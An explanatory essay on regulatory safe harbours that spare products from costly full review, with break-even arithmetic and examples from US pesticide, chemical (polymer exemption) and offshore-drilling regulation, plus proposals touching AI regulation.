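# Safe harbour exemptions from costly regulatory analysis in technology regulation

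## What a safe harbour from regulatory analysis is

A safe harbour is a provision in a law or regulation that treats particular conduct as complying with a broader, vaguer rule. A standard example is a city that bans vehicles from its parks unless they have a reasonable need to enter. Someone has to judge each need, which takes time, and two wardens may judge the same case differently. If the city adds a provision that emergency vehicles on official business may enter, an ambulance driver no longer has to justify entering, though the driver of an ice-cream van still does.

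Technology regulators also use safe harbours, where judging each case is far more expensive. New chemicals, medicines and pesticides often have to go through full review, the costly analysis of a product's risks, and often of its costs and benefits, that a regulator requires before anyone may sell or use the product. A safe harbour here is a rule that treats a product meeting stated conditions as acceptable without full review. A regulator that offers this shorter route and sends all other products to full review runs a two-track regime.

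American pesticide law contains an example of a safe harbour. Most pesticides need a licence, called a registration, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Products made from certain low-risk ingredients, such as garlic or mint oil, do not, although some states require their own registration. To qualify for the exemption, a product must meet entry conditions, mainly that every active ingredient is on a list EPA publishes. Exclusions bar some products that meet those conditions. For example, a garlic spray must be registered if its label claims to protect against disease-carrying ticks. The maker, rather than EPA, decides whether a product qualifies, which is called self-certification.

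Any quick test makes two kinds of mistake. It can exempt a hazardous product from full review (a false negative) or send a harmless product through one (a false positive). Tighter entry conditions usually mean fewer false negatives and more false positives. Whether a safe harbour is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious each mistake is, and on how much a full review costs.

Hazard is the ability to cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is in use. Dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift onto neighbouring fields, is as hazardous in a sealed drum as in a sprayer, but its risk depends on how much farmers spray, near which crops and in what weather. Entry conditions tend to describe hazard, because a producer can examine a product before sale but cannot examine how buyers will later use it. For artificial intelligence, the equivalent is a hazardous capability,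 meaning something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

### Devices that resemble a safe harbour

Lawyers and legislators use the phrase loosely, and several neighbouring devices go by the same name or do a similar job.

An outright exemption removes a whole category from a rule unconditionally. If the park's ban did not cover bicycles, cyclists would not have to show anything. A safe harbour has conditions, and a product that stops meeting them falls back under the ordinary rule. A provision's legal label does not settle which of the two it is. The garlic spray is in substance in a safe harbour, because its maker has to keep to a list of ingredients and a set of labelling rules, even though American lawyers call it "exempt".

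A rebuttable presumption is a legal assumption that stands unless someone disproves it. The park's warden might presume that any van carrying a delivery note has a reasonable need to enter, unless someone shows that the driver isn't making a delivery. A presumption only determines who has to provide the proof, whereas a true safe harbour settles the question. Presumptions can also work against a product, as when a regulator assumes that it is dangerous above some threshold unless the producer proves otherwise.

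Under a notification route, the producer tells the regulator what it plans to sell and goes ahead if the regulator does not object within a set period. Agency staff still look at each product, if briefly. A legislator can make notification one of the conditions of a safe harbour, but notification alone does not determine which products are acceptable.

A size threshold exempts anything below a set quantity, such as vehicles under a certain weight, chemicals under a certain tonnage, or firms under a certain turnover. Size is a rough proxy for the total harm a product could do, and it fails where a small amount can do great damage.

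Probably the most familiar kind of safe harbour is the one against liability, which protects people from lawsuits or penalties. American law shields company managers who publish financial forecasts in good faith, and internet service providers whose customers infringe copyright, if they meet certain conditions. Some proposals for AI developers use the phrase in this sense. A firm with a liability safe harbour may still have to give its regulator a complete risk assessment, and a firm that is exempt from the assessment may still be sued for negligence if its product injures someone.

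### Two kinds of regulatory analysis

"Regulatory analysis" also has two meanings. It can mean an agency's analysis of a rule it wants to issue or of a product a company wants to sell.

American agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of most large rules since President Reagan's executive order of 1981. The current requirement comes from President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993. It says agencies should "assess all costs and benefits of available regulatory alternatives", including those that are hard to measure, as McCabe (2026) recounts in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, checks the analyses. In February 2025 President Trump extended OIRA's review to the independent agencies, with a carve-out for the Federal Reserve. Graham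 and Noe (2026) note that this reform had long had bipartisan support.

"Economically significant" rules require the most detailed analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of pending rules dated 19 July, defines these as rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or have a material adverse effect on such things as a sector of the economy, jobs, public health or the environment. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million, but according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*, President Trump restored the old level when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

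The manual for these analyses, the budget office's Circular A-4, went through the same reversal. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 2003 text with a version of more than 90 pages, which applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the one of 17 September 2003. The office did so the following month, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The $100 million threshold and the 2003 circular therefore apply.

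This kind of analysis informs a decision but is not necessarily the legal test for it. That difference was central to a 2026 dispute over air pollution. In January, EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting smog and fine particles. McCabe, who worked on such rules at EPA under President Obama, expects more pollution as a result, because officials will see costs in dollars but no benefits in dollars to compare them with. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a lawyers' commentary published by Mondaq, argues that the new practice does not change the legal tests for air pollution limits, which Congress set in the Clean Air Act and which mostly do not require comparing costs with monetised benefits. The legal point seems right, but it does not resolve McCabe's concern, because the commentary also acknowledges that the change affects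 how EPA sets its priorities.

The legal test for pesticides is a weighing of costs and benefits. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, nobody may distribute or sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it, with certain exceptions. According to EPA's *Summary of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, a company seeking registration has to prove several things, one of which is that its product, if people use it as specified, will not normally have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Congress defined "unreasonable" by reference to the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide, so EPA can register a dangerous pesticide if it does enough good and refuse a mildly harmful one if it does very little.

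The applicant submits studies, which EPA's staff use to assess the risks. The staff then consider any assessments of the product's benefits and decide whether the proposed uses pass the test. The resulting registration specifies crops, application rates, timing and methods. EPA does not consider benefits, however, when it judges whether residues of the pesticide in food are safe or how the pesticide affects endangered species.

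A case about dicamba shows how broad this weighing can be. In October 2018 EPA granted conditional registrations to three dicamba products for use on soybeans and cotton bred to tolerate the chemical. The law allowed this only if the applicants had supplied "satisfactory data" and the change would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable adverse effects. In 2020 a federal appeals court held, in *National Family Farm Coalition v. USEPA*, that the registrations violated the statute. According to *Catch the Drift* (Kimbrell, 2021), the court found that EPA had substantially underestimated the amount of dicamba sprayed, the number of injury reports and the cost of the crop damage. EPA had also ignored some costs, including the economic losses from the registrations' anti-competitive effects and the strife in farming communities where one neighbour's spray had ruined another's crop.

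Full review can cover market structure and disputes between neighbours, and a court can send a decision back to an agency that overlooked them. Full review can also reach the wrong result, so a regulator deciding whether to trust a safe harbour should compare the safe harbour's wrong exemptions with the errors made under full review.

Both kinds of analysis can apply when an agency writes or rewrites a safe harbour, because the safe harbour is itself a rule. OIRA's July list includes a proposed rule from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on substances "generally recognized as safe". Makers have long been able to use these food ingredients without the FDA's approval if they judge that qualified experts accept them as safe. OIRA classifies the proposal as not economically significant, so the FDA does not have to do the most detailed form of analysis, even though the proposal would change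 one of the country's broadest self-certification schemes.

### Why full review is costly

Much of the expense comes from producing data. A pesticide applicant has to supply studies in many categories, from the chemistry of the product to the residues it leaves behind. Congress protected these studies as property, so other companies may not use them to support applications for similar pesticides for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law* (2012). Isolating the expense of the review itself is hard, since a careful firm would run some of the same tests for its own purposes.

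The cost of regulatory analysis also falls on products with little regard to how hazardous they are. Ferguson and Gray (1989), one of them general counsel of the pesticide makers' association and the other a lawyer at EPA, examined amendments to the pesticide statute when EPA was under heavy criticism for slow registration. They concluded that the amendments would give greater assurance about risks but could also speed the abandonment of some useful products, especially older ones that needed significant additional testing. A company pays for tests when it expects sales to cover them, so the products that disappear first are those with small markets, whether or not they are dangerous. These losses are hard to see because nobody keeps a register of products that firms decided not to defend.

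Delay is easier to measure for rules than for products. On 19 July 2026, the proposal on food ingredients had been with OIRA for 230 days and a proposal on eligibility for food stamps for 268. Politics can also hold up rules, so these numbers are at most an upper limit on how long OIRA's checking of the analysis delays them.

In his proposal *Reforming regulation* (October 2026), Leiserson blames the analysis for part of the delay. He focuses on "transfer rules", which move money through taxes or benefits and made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review between 2002 and 2023. Formal cost-benefit analysis counts one party's gain as cancelling another's loss, so it leaves out the transfer that the rule is meant to make. In 2024, for example, the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships and expected them to raise over $100 billion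 in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of the package, its analysis found $163 million in lower compliance costs for businesses and no other material economic effect.

Leiserson would exempt such rules because officials learn almost nothing useful from the analysis. The garlic spray is exempt from review because its ingredients are mild. Full review of a product is not worthwhile if the product is almost certainly harmless, or if the available tests could not tell a harmful product from a harmless one, but only the first is a good reason to let the product through.

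### Five questions for any two-track regime

Safe harbours in different fields share a name and little else, and five questions bring out the differences.

1. What are the entry conditions? They may concern what a product contains, what it can do, how people will use it or how closely it resembles something already on the market. A list of ingredients leaves little to argue about. A condition such as "low risk" brings back the case-by-case judgement that the safe harbour was supposed to avoid.

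2. Who decides that a product meets them? It may be the regulator, an outside examiner or the producer. Self-certification is the quickest and gives the decision to the party with the most to gain from a yes. The maker of a garlic spray does not have to tell EPA that the product exists.

3. On what evidence? For the spray, a recipe and a label will do. Other regimes ask for laboratory results, and those are harder to interpret when the producer has to show that a hazard is absent, since a test that finds nothing may only have been a weak test.

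4. Which features exclude a product? Exclusions deal with the dangers that the drafters could foresee. They offer no help with a danger that nobody had thought of when the agency wrote the rule.

5. How does a product lose its place? This is partly a question of whether anyone is watching. EPA goes on evaluating registered pesticides as new information comes in, and it may cancel or amend a registration if current use may cause unreasonable adverse effects. The statute, in the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, also defines an "imminent hazard". It covers the situation in which continued use during the time that cancellation takes would be likely to do such harm. For the garlic spray EPA has no file to reopen. A spray that breaks one of the conditions becomes an unregistered pesticide, which is illegal to sell, but someone has to notice. If a listed ingredient turns out to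 be worse than EPA thought, the agency has to amend the list, and until it does so every maker that uses the ingredient keeps the short route.

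## When skipping the full review is worth it

A regulator who lets garlic sprays skip registration saves the cost of reviewing them but accepts a small risk that one of them is dangerous. Whether this is worthwhile depends on seven quantities.

### The break-even condition

A share p of the new products that reach a regulator in a year is hazardous, and each hazardous product does harm worth H if nobody stops it. Full review costs R per product and prevents the harm with probability q. A short test costs k per product, catches a share s of the hazardous products and clears a share c of the harmless ones.

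If the regulator reviews everything, each product costs R, and a hazardous one still does its harm whenever the review fails. The expected cost per product is:

R + p(1 − q)H

In a two-track regime every product pays k for the test. Full review then takes the hazardous products that the test catches, a share ps of the total, and the harmless ones that it fails to clear, a share (1 − p)(1 − c). Some of the hazardous products get through the review anyway. The others, p(1 − s), never see a reviewer. The expected cost is:

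k + R[ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)] + ps(1 − q)H + p(1 − s)H

Subtract the second cost from the first and much of the harm cancels, because full review would also have missed some of the products that the test wrongly exempts. Two tracks cost less when:

R[(1 − p)c + p(1 − s)] − k > p(1 − s)qH

Skipping the full review is worth it when the saving on reviews, minus the cost of the exemption tests, exceeds the harm from wrong exemptions that full review would have prevented.

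Suppose 1% of products are hazardous. The safe harbour test costs $50,000 per product, catches 90% of the hazardous products and clears 95% of the harmless ones. Full review costs $2 million per product and prevents the harm 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 products, 10 are hazardous. The test catches nine of them and sends about 50 harmless products to a needless review, so the regulator runs about 59 full reviews instead of 1,000. That saves about $1.83 billion after paying for the tests. The test also wrongly exempts one hazardous product, whose harm full review would have had an 80% chance of preventing. The exemption is therefore worth it if the harm from that product would be less than about $2.3 billion. If the test catches only half the hazardous products, five are wrongly exempted and the break-even harm per product falls to about $460 million.

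With the same numbers, two tracks are better than reviewing nothing only if the harm exceeds about $23 million. Below that, the tests and the 59 reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. A safe harbour is therefore worthwhile only within a range of harm, and that range changes a lot when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Two tracks beat no review if harm is above | Two tracks beat universal review if harm is below |
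|---|---|---|
| None | $23 million | $2.3 billion |
| Test catches 50% of hazardous products | $40 million | $460 million |
| Test catches 99% of hazardous products | $21 million | $23 billion |
| Test clears only 50% of harmless products | $147 million | $1.2 billion |
| Only 0.1% of products are hazardous | $211 million | $23 billion |
| Full review costs $200,000 | $9 million | $173 million |

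The upper limit on tolerable harm depends mostly on p(1 − s), the share of all products that are hazardous and slip through. Halving that share roughly doubles the limit. Clearing every harmless product, instead of 95% of them, would raise it only from $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion. A regulator paying for a better test should therefore put the money into catching more hazards. If a hazardous product does $2 billion of harm, raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% is worth almost $800,000 per product, about sixteen times the price of the test.

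The quantity p(1 − s) is also the hardest to measure. A regulator learns that a review was needless by doing it, but a wrong exemption produces no review that would reveal the mistake. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the upper limit will be off by about the same factor.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each mistake separately, but a badly drawn entry condition can wrongly exempt many products at once. If ten hazardous products share an ingredient that the drafters misjudged, the test misses all ten. This may not raise the expected number of wrong exemptions above what independent mistakes would produce, or the expected loss if harms simply add up. But the combined harm is often greater than the sum of the separate harms. If the same chemical pollutes every well in a town, for example, residents cannot switch to a clean one. Producers also tend to move towards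 whatever is exempt, which enlarges the class. A short route that admits one member of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, may admit its relatives for the same reason.

The values of p and s are not fixed either, because producers read the entry conditions and design products to fit them. This makes products safer when the conditions describe the hazard itself, since a maker might replace a toxic ingredient with a mild one. But when the conditions describe a proxy for the hazard, producers can qualify without reducing it. American mortgage lenders, for example, had reason to nudge borrowers just under a limit on debt payments of 43% of income. A test that caught 90% of hazardous products before the safe harbour existed may catch far fewer afterwards.

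Full review changes how firms behave before they apply. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how approval works in medicines. The regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather for itself, so the firm tests more. The firm also expects to submit other products later, and a good reputation with the regulator can make those approvals more likely and faster. A company that only self-certifies has neither incentive.

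In the other direction, the formula understates the benefit of safe harbours, because it counts savings only on products that someone submits and not on the small-market ones that firms drop because of the cost of testing. In one of the few attempts to measure such losses, a working paper cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Janßen and colleagues estimated that the European Union's data protection regulation drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit to consumers by about a third. The regulation does not require approval before sale, so these figures only hint at what full review might do, but they suggest that the missing products can matter more than the fees.

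### When the harm has no upper bound

H is an average, and for some technologies experience is a poor guide to it. If 99 in 100 hazardous products do $10 million of harm and the hundredth does $500 billion, the average is about $5 billion, more than double the break-even figure in the first example. Yet a regulator who had seen 50 hazardous products reach the market would have a 60% chance of never having seen a $500 billion one. In that case, the regulator would estimate H at $10 million and scrap the short test as well.

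Carpenter and Ezell give the example of stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of believing that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico is an example involving a safe harbour. American law requires an environmental impact statement before a federal decision that would significantly affect the environment. A 2014 Government Accountability Office report, cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, put the average time for a statement at 1,675 days and the cost at between $250,000 and $2 million. These figures are rough, as the report's title includes the words "little information exists". To avoid the expense, agencies define "categorical exclusions", classes of action that they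 have found do not normally have significant effects. These exclusions are safe harbours because they exempt such actions from the review.

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then oversaw offshore drilling, approved BP's exploration plan for Macondo under a categorical exclusion. The exclusion had exceptions, including one for relatively untested deep water, but the agency did not apply that exception to Macondo, which lay under some 1,500 metres of sea. The agency's earlier, broader studies of drilling in the Gulf had assumed a large spill would be a few thousand barrels. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil before engineers capped it. BP later put its costs at about $65 billion.

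A $2 million impact statement would have paid for itself if it cut the chance of a $65 billion disaster by one in 32,500. This calculation overstates the case for full review, partly because years of delay would have cost BP far more than the statement did. A statement is also unlikely to have prevented the blowout. Investigators traced it to a failed cement seal, a misread pressure test and a blowout preventer that did not close the well. An environmental study written before drilling would probably have examined none of these, so q in the formula may have been low. The stronger argument for a statement is that it might have made someone plan for a spill of that size.

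Suppose a product could do $1 trillion of harm, as an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help might. With the other numbers unchanged, a safe harbour is worthwhile under the formula only if the test misses fewer than about one hazardous product in 4,400. But universal review also does badly at this scale. If it fails one time in five, the expected remaining harm is $2 billion per product reviewed, so the regulator needs a better review or a ban.

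### Release, wait or stop

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches a similar three-way division through signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. In his model scientists run an experiment that gives a new technology a score. Harmful technologies score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The regulator chooses a cut-off and stops anything that scores above it. The best cut-off depends on the ratio between two expected costs:

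(chance of harmless × extra cost of stopping a harmless technology) ÷ (chance of harmful × extra cost of releasing a harmful one)

When the ratio is very small, the best cut-off is so low that almost any result would lead the regulator to stop the technology, so there is no point in waiting for the experiment. Kaivanto identifies this case with the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. When the ratio is very large, almost any result would lead to release, which he identifies with a weak "innovation principle". In between, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Because the costs are finite, no cut-off rules out a surprise completely, and the regulator also has to choose how small a chance of one to ignore.

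The width of the middle range depends on how well the science separates harmful from harmless. If it cannot separate them at all, the middle range disappears, and the regulator should stop everything when the ratio is below one and release everything when it is above one. Likewise, in a two-track regime, if the short test is no better than a coin toss, the two limits in the table meet at $250 million even when the test is free, and a safe harbour is never the best policy. Kaivanto also concludes that people who do not trust the science behave as though it could not separate harmful from harmless, so they split into a camp that wants to ban and a camp that wants to release.

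His analysis also counts against exempting a product merely because harm is improbable. A small probability strongly affects the cut-off, but it has to be multiplied by the loss from being wrong, so no single probability is negligible for every product.

Kaivanto's thresholds do not apply directly to safe harbours, because stopping a technology is a more drastic step than sending it to full review. He suggests using his model to organise a decision rather than to calculate one, and concedes that interest groups would dispute every number in it. He thinks it fails altogether for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can estimate the costs of a mistake without listing all their uses, which is impossible. He applies the model to regulatory sandboxes, which let a firm try a product on a limited scale for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. In his account, a sandbox works by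 limiting the possible damage so that the ratio stays in the middle range.

### Releasing to a few people first

Regulators who set up a sandbox must decide how many people should take part in the trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, answer this using a model with one developer and two periods. Each user benefits from the product but may also harm everyone else. The developer expects this harm to be smaller than the public does.

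In the first period, the regulator compares a user's benefit with the expected harm from that user to the whole population. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release the product to everyone at once, which makes this step a safe harbour of sorts. If not, the regulator caps the number of users and treats the release as a test. A bigger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also exposes more people to possible harm. In the second period, the regulator uses the test results to either approve the product for everyone or withdraw it.

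The best test size depends on the value of learning. Suppose a million people might eventually use the product, a test on 10,000 users would settle the matter for certain, and a test on 2,500 would have a 50% chance of settling it. If the expected gain per eventual user from learning is 1% of the expected net harm per tester, the best test has 2,500 users. If the gain is 2%, the best test has 10,000.

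Guerreiro and colleagues' main result is that this mechanism does better than ordinary taxes on the product. If developers must pay for damage after it happens, those who expect little damage expect to pay little, so they release too much. Limited liability weakens the deterrent further, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but a cap on users works without that knowledge. Developers would have an incentive to hide their optimism, because in the model those who claim to be pessimistic pay less.

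The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the regulator shares the public's beliefs, which the model uses to define the best outcome, so a regulator who is too fearful or too relaxed will not find the right cap. The second, more important assumption is that withdrawing the product in the second period ends the harm. This is reasonable for a banking app but not for a solvent that has reached the groundwater. For products like the solvent, a small first release limits the damage but does not undo it.

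Regulators have more than two options. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a limit that depends only on how confident the regulator is that the technology is safe, widening as confidence rises and narrowing as it falls. A safe harbour with fixed entry conditions is much cruder because its boundary moves only when someone rewrites the rule.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long studied a related choice between precise rules, such as "no vehicle over two tonnes", and open-ended standards, such as "no unreasonable use of vehicles". Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner argued in 1974 that a precise law is cheaper to enforce and easier to plan around, but will ban some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the difference is timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas a judge or official settles the content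 of a standard afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so it is the better choice when the same question comes up often.

Kaplow's point adds the cost of setting up the safe harbour to the formula. Suppose it costs $20 million to write the entry conditions and defend them in court. In the first example, if a hazardous product does $1 billion of harm, two tracks save about $1 million per product, so the regulator recovers the setup cost after about 20 products. If the harm is $2 billion, the saving falls to about $230,000 per product, and recovering the cost takes about 86 products. A safe harbour for a technology with three products a year may never recover its setup cost, even if each exemption is sensible.

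A safe harbour is a rule inside a standard, which reduces the cost of one of the errors that Ehrlich and Posner described. If a harmless product fails the entry conditions, its maker can still try to satisfy the standard through full review, so the mistake costs R. The opposite error is not reduced in this way, because a hazardous product that meets the conditions goes straight to market.

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on regulating the most advanced AI models, says that rules give companies more legal certainty, while broad principles encourage them to invent new safety measures. A company that has met a fixed list of conditions gains no legal benefit from exceeding them. This missing incentive matters most when the technology is new and the people writing the list know little about it. At that stage, there are also too few cases to justify the cost of writing one.

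### If analysis becomes cheap

The case for a safe harbour depends on R being large, and AI may reduce R. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will do much of the work of complying with regulation, including testing other AI models, compiling reports, tracking changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. If R and k both fell to a tenth of their values in the first example, the break-even harm would fall from $2.3 billion to about $230 million. A regulator worried about a $1 billion harm should then close the safe harbour and review everything.

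The arithmetic is right, but R may not fall that far. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation will not remove physical work, tasks that need human judgement, or waiting periods such as a rule that a developer must hold back a new model for six months. They expect these remaining costs to be larger than does Paul Ohm, a law professor who has predicted that the burden of compliance will fall almost to zero. For chemicals and medicines, the remaining costs are probably most of the total. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main expense of approval regulation is the experiments before the decision, and automating the write-up does not shorten a two-year feeding study. The argument is much stronger for AI models and financial products, where most of the evidence is already on a computer.

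Automation would improve the short test too, so cheaper analysis weakens the case for exemption only if the cost of full review falls faster than the test improves. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a regulation takes effect only once a tool exists that makes compliance cheap. In their illustration, the law covers AI models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen, and the tool must determine whether a model is covered with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, at no more than $10,000 a model. With that test in the first example and full review still at $2 million, the break-even harm rises to about $24 billion. If full review also becomes ten times cheaper, the break-even harm falls to $2.3 billion, almost exactly its original value.

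O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators could offer safe harbours to firms that use automated compliance tools. If a firm properly uses an approved tool, a regulator might inspect it less often or grant it a rebuttable presumption of compliance. They would deny this protection to firms that manipulate the tool or give it incomplete information.

They acknowledge a serious weakness in their trigger. The dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that can detect it, and the law applies to no one until the tool exists. Someone who wanted to build a model that can design pathogens could also use the tool's results to train the model.

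## New chemicals in the United States

Most industrial chemicals in the United States, from dyes to paint resins, fall under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. EPA keeps a list, called the Inventory, of chemicals already in commerce, and any chemical not on it counts as new. A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts.

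The notice covers the chemical's identity, its uses, the planned amounts and the people likely to be exposed to it. The company must submit any safety studies it has, but it does not have to run new ones before applying. Most notices lack some of the detail that reviewers need, according to EPA's 2024 rule revising the procedure, *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. The reviewers fill the gaps with cautious assumptions. The company often responds with better figures, and the reviewers then redo part of the assessment.

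Until Congress passed the Lautenberg amendments in 2016, a company could start production when the review period ended unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk. EPA must now make one of five findings on every notice: that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to tell, that large production will lead to substantial exposure, or that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. Only the last finding lets the company proceed without restrictions. EPA can extend the review to 180 days. If it misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the fee, but the company still has to wait for a finding.

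The amendments also require EPA to judge a chemical's risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". Under the 1976 Act, EPA had weighed that risk against the cost of restricting the chemical, much as it does for pesticides. Full review of a new chemical in the United States is therefore an analysis of risk alone, whereas costs and benefits can still decide whether the most dangerous chemicals are authorised in Europe.

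Section 5(h)(4) of the Act allows EPA to exempt a new chemical, or a class of them, from the review by rule if it finds that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. This test is stricter than "not likely to", which is enough for a chemical that EPA has reviewed individually. In 2016 Congress added a reference to vulnerable groups to section 5(h)(4), but not the words about costs. EPA's three main exemptions under the section cover polymers, small quantities, and chemicals that hardly reach people or the environment.

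### Why large molecules get a pass

Polymers are long chains of small units called monomers, and include plastics, synthetic fibres and the binders in paint. In May 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association asked EPA to exempt every polymer whose monomers were already on the Inventory. EPA refused because some of those polymers could be dangerous, but it agreed to exempt a narrower class. It explained its reasons in the Federal Register (1984), the US government's official journal. *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions; Revisions of Exemptions for Polymers* (1995) revised the conditions for the exemption.

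The argument for the exemption is that a chemical usually has to get inside an organism to harm it, unless it does damage on contact, and large molecules have more trouble crossing membranes. Chemists measure the mass of molecules in daltons, and one dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. A water molecule weighs 18 daltons and a table sugar molecule 342. A polymer with an average weight of at least 1,000 daltons can qualify for the exemption.

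Any batch of polymer contains chains of many lengths, and the shortest may be small enough for the body to absorb even when the average chain is too large. EPA therefore also limits the share of the polymer's weight that comes from small molecules. These limits are tighter for the largest polymers, which have no limit on reactive groups.

| Average molecular weight | Share below 500 daltons | Share below 1,000 daltons | Reactive groups |
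|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to under 10,000 daltons | under 10% | under 25% | limited |
| 10,000 daltons or more | under 2% | under 5% | no limit |

Reactive groups are parts of a molecule that bond readily with other molecules, including those in living tissue. They can also irritate a cell membrane enough to let the polymer through. EPA does not limit groups that rarely react in the body, such as carboxylic acids. It allows groups of moderate concern, such as epoxides, at up to one per 1,000 daltons of polymer, and most others at up to one per 5,000. It sets no limit for polymers above 10,000 daltons, because it does not expect the body to absorb molecules that large.

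A polyester of any molecular size also qualifies if its maker uses only ingredients on a list that EPA has approved. EPA uses the same kind of list for garlic sprays.

### The exclusions

Some polymers don't qualify for the exemption even if they pass every size test. The main exclusion covers cationic polymers, which carry a positive charge in water. Water treatment plants use them, and some are highly toxic to fish. A cationic polymer can still qualify if it is an insoluble solid that customers will use only as a solid, or if it has no more than one charged group per 5,000 daltons.

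The exemption also excludes polymers that are designed to break down, or can reasonably be expected to break down substantially, because the pieces may be small enough for the body to absorb. It excludes polymers containing elements outside a short list, and polymers built from monomers that are not on the Inventory. EPA wants to have seen each monomer before because the exemption does not limit how much of it may remain in the polymer.

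EPA added an exclusion in 1995 because large polymers are not always safe. In a two-year study, rats that inhaled a super-absorbent polymer, the kind used in nappies, developed lung tumours. The polymer weighed more than a million daltons and had neither reactive groups nor small fragments, so it would have passed every test in the table. EPA suspected that the polymer's capacity to absorb water caused the tumours, and reasoned that molecules too big for the lung to absorb may stay there. The exclusion covered polymers of 10,000 daltons or more that can absorb their own weight in water. The polymer in the study exceeded both thresholds about a hundredfold. The manufacturer 3M objected that the exclusion rested on a single study, and EPA conceded that it could not establish an exact limit.

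EPA was less cautious about polymers that do not dissolve in water. Rats and hamsters that inhaled photocopier toner had suffered lasting lung damage, so in 1993 EPA proposed that makers of large insoluble polymers protect workers from the dust. After industry objected, EPA checked 553 recent exemption notices. Only 18 concerned polymers of this kind, and only one of those might have posed an inhalation risk. A full review of that polymer found no reason for concern, and EPA dropped the condition. But 18 is a small sample, and even if 15% of such polymers were hazardous, all 18 would be harmless about one time in twenty.

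### One polymer through the test

Suppose a company develops a binder for wood varnish, an acrylic polymer with an average molecular weight of 4,000 daltons. All its monomers are on the Inventory, and it contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. A laboratory separates the molecules by size and finds that those below 500 daltons make up 3% of the weight and those below 1,000 make up 8%. The limits are 10% and 25%, so the polymer passes.

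A tenth of the polymer's weight comes from glycidyl methacrylate, a monomer whose epoxide group helps the varnish harden. Each unit weighs 142 daltons. An average chain contains 400 daltons of it, or about 2.8 units, which is one epoxide group for every 1,420 daltons of polymer. The limit is one per 1,000 daltons, so the polymer also meets this limit. At a 15% share, there would be one group for every 947 daltons, and the company would have to send EPA a full notice.

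Suppose the company replaces the epoxide monomer with one that contains an amine to make the varnish stick better. Amines pick up a positive charge in water, so the polymer counts as cationic. Each unit of this monomer weighs 157 daltons. At 3% of the polymer's weight, there is about one charged group for every 5,200 daltons, which is just within the limit. At 4%, there is about one for every 3,900 daltons, and the polymer loses the exemption.

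If the varnish passes, the company signs a certificate on the day it starts production and keeps it with the laboratory results. By the following 31 January it tells EPA how many exempt polymers it began making during the year, but it does not have to name them. In 2010 EPA estimated that this paperwork cost $372 per polymer, compared with $8,269 for a premanufacture notice.

The company might also add a monomer with a fluorinated side chain to make the varnish repel oil. This would hardly change the size of the molecules. In 1990 the company would have needed to file a full notice for this version. In 2000 it could have self-certified the polymer, and today it would need to file a full notice again.

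### From a notice to a certificate

The 1984 exemption was a shortened review. A manufacturer had to send EPA a limited notice 21 days before starting production. The notice had to give the polymer's identity, its uses, the levels of leftover small molecules and any safety data the manufacturer had. EPA could extend the review to the full 90 days if questions remained.

EPA also excluded seven classes of polymer from the exemption, some because they were known to be hazardous and others, such as those with less than 32% carbon, because its staff had seen too few of them. Manufacturers asked EPA to exempt any plastic that the FDA had approved for contact with food. EPA declined because the FDA approves a plastic only for particular uses, while a company could use an exempt polymer in ways the FDA had never considered.

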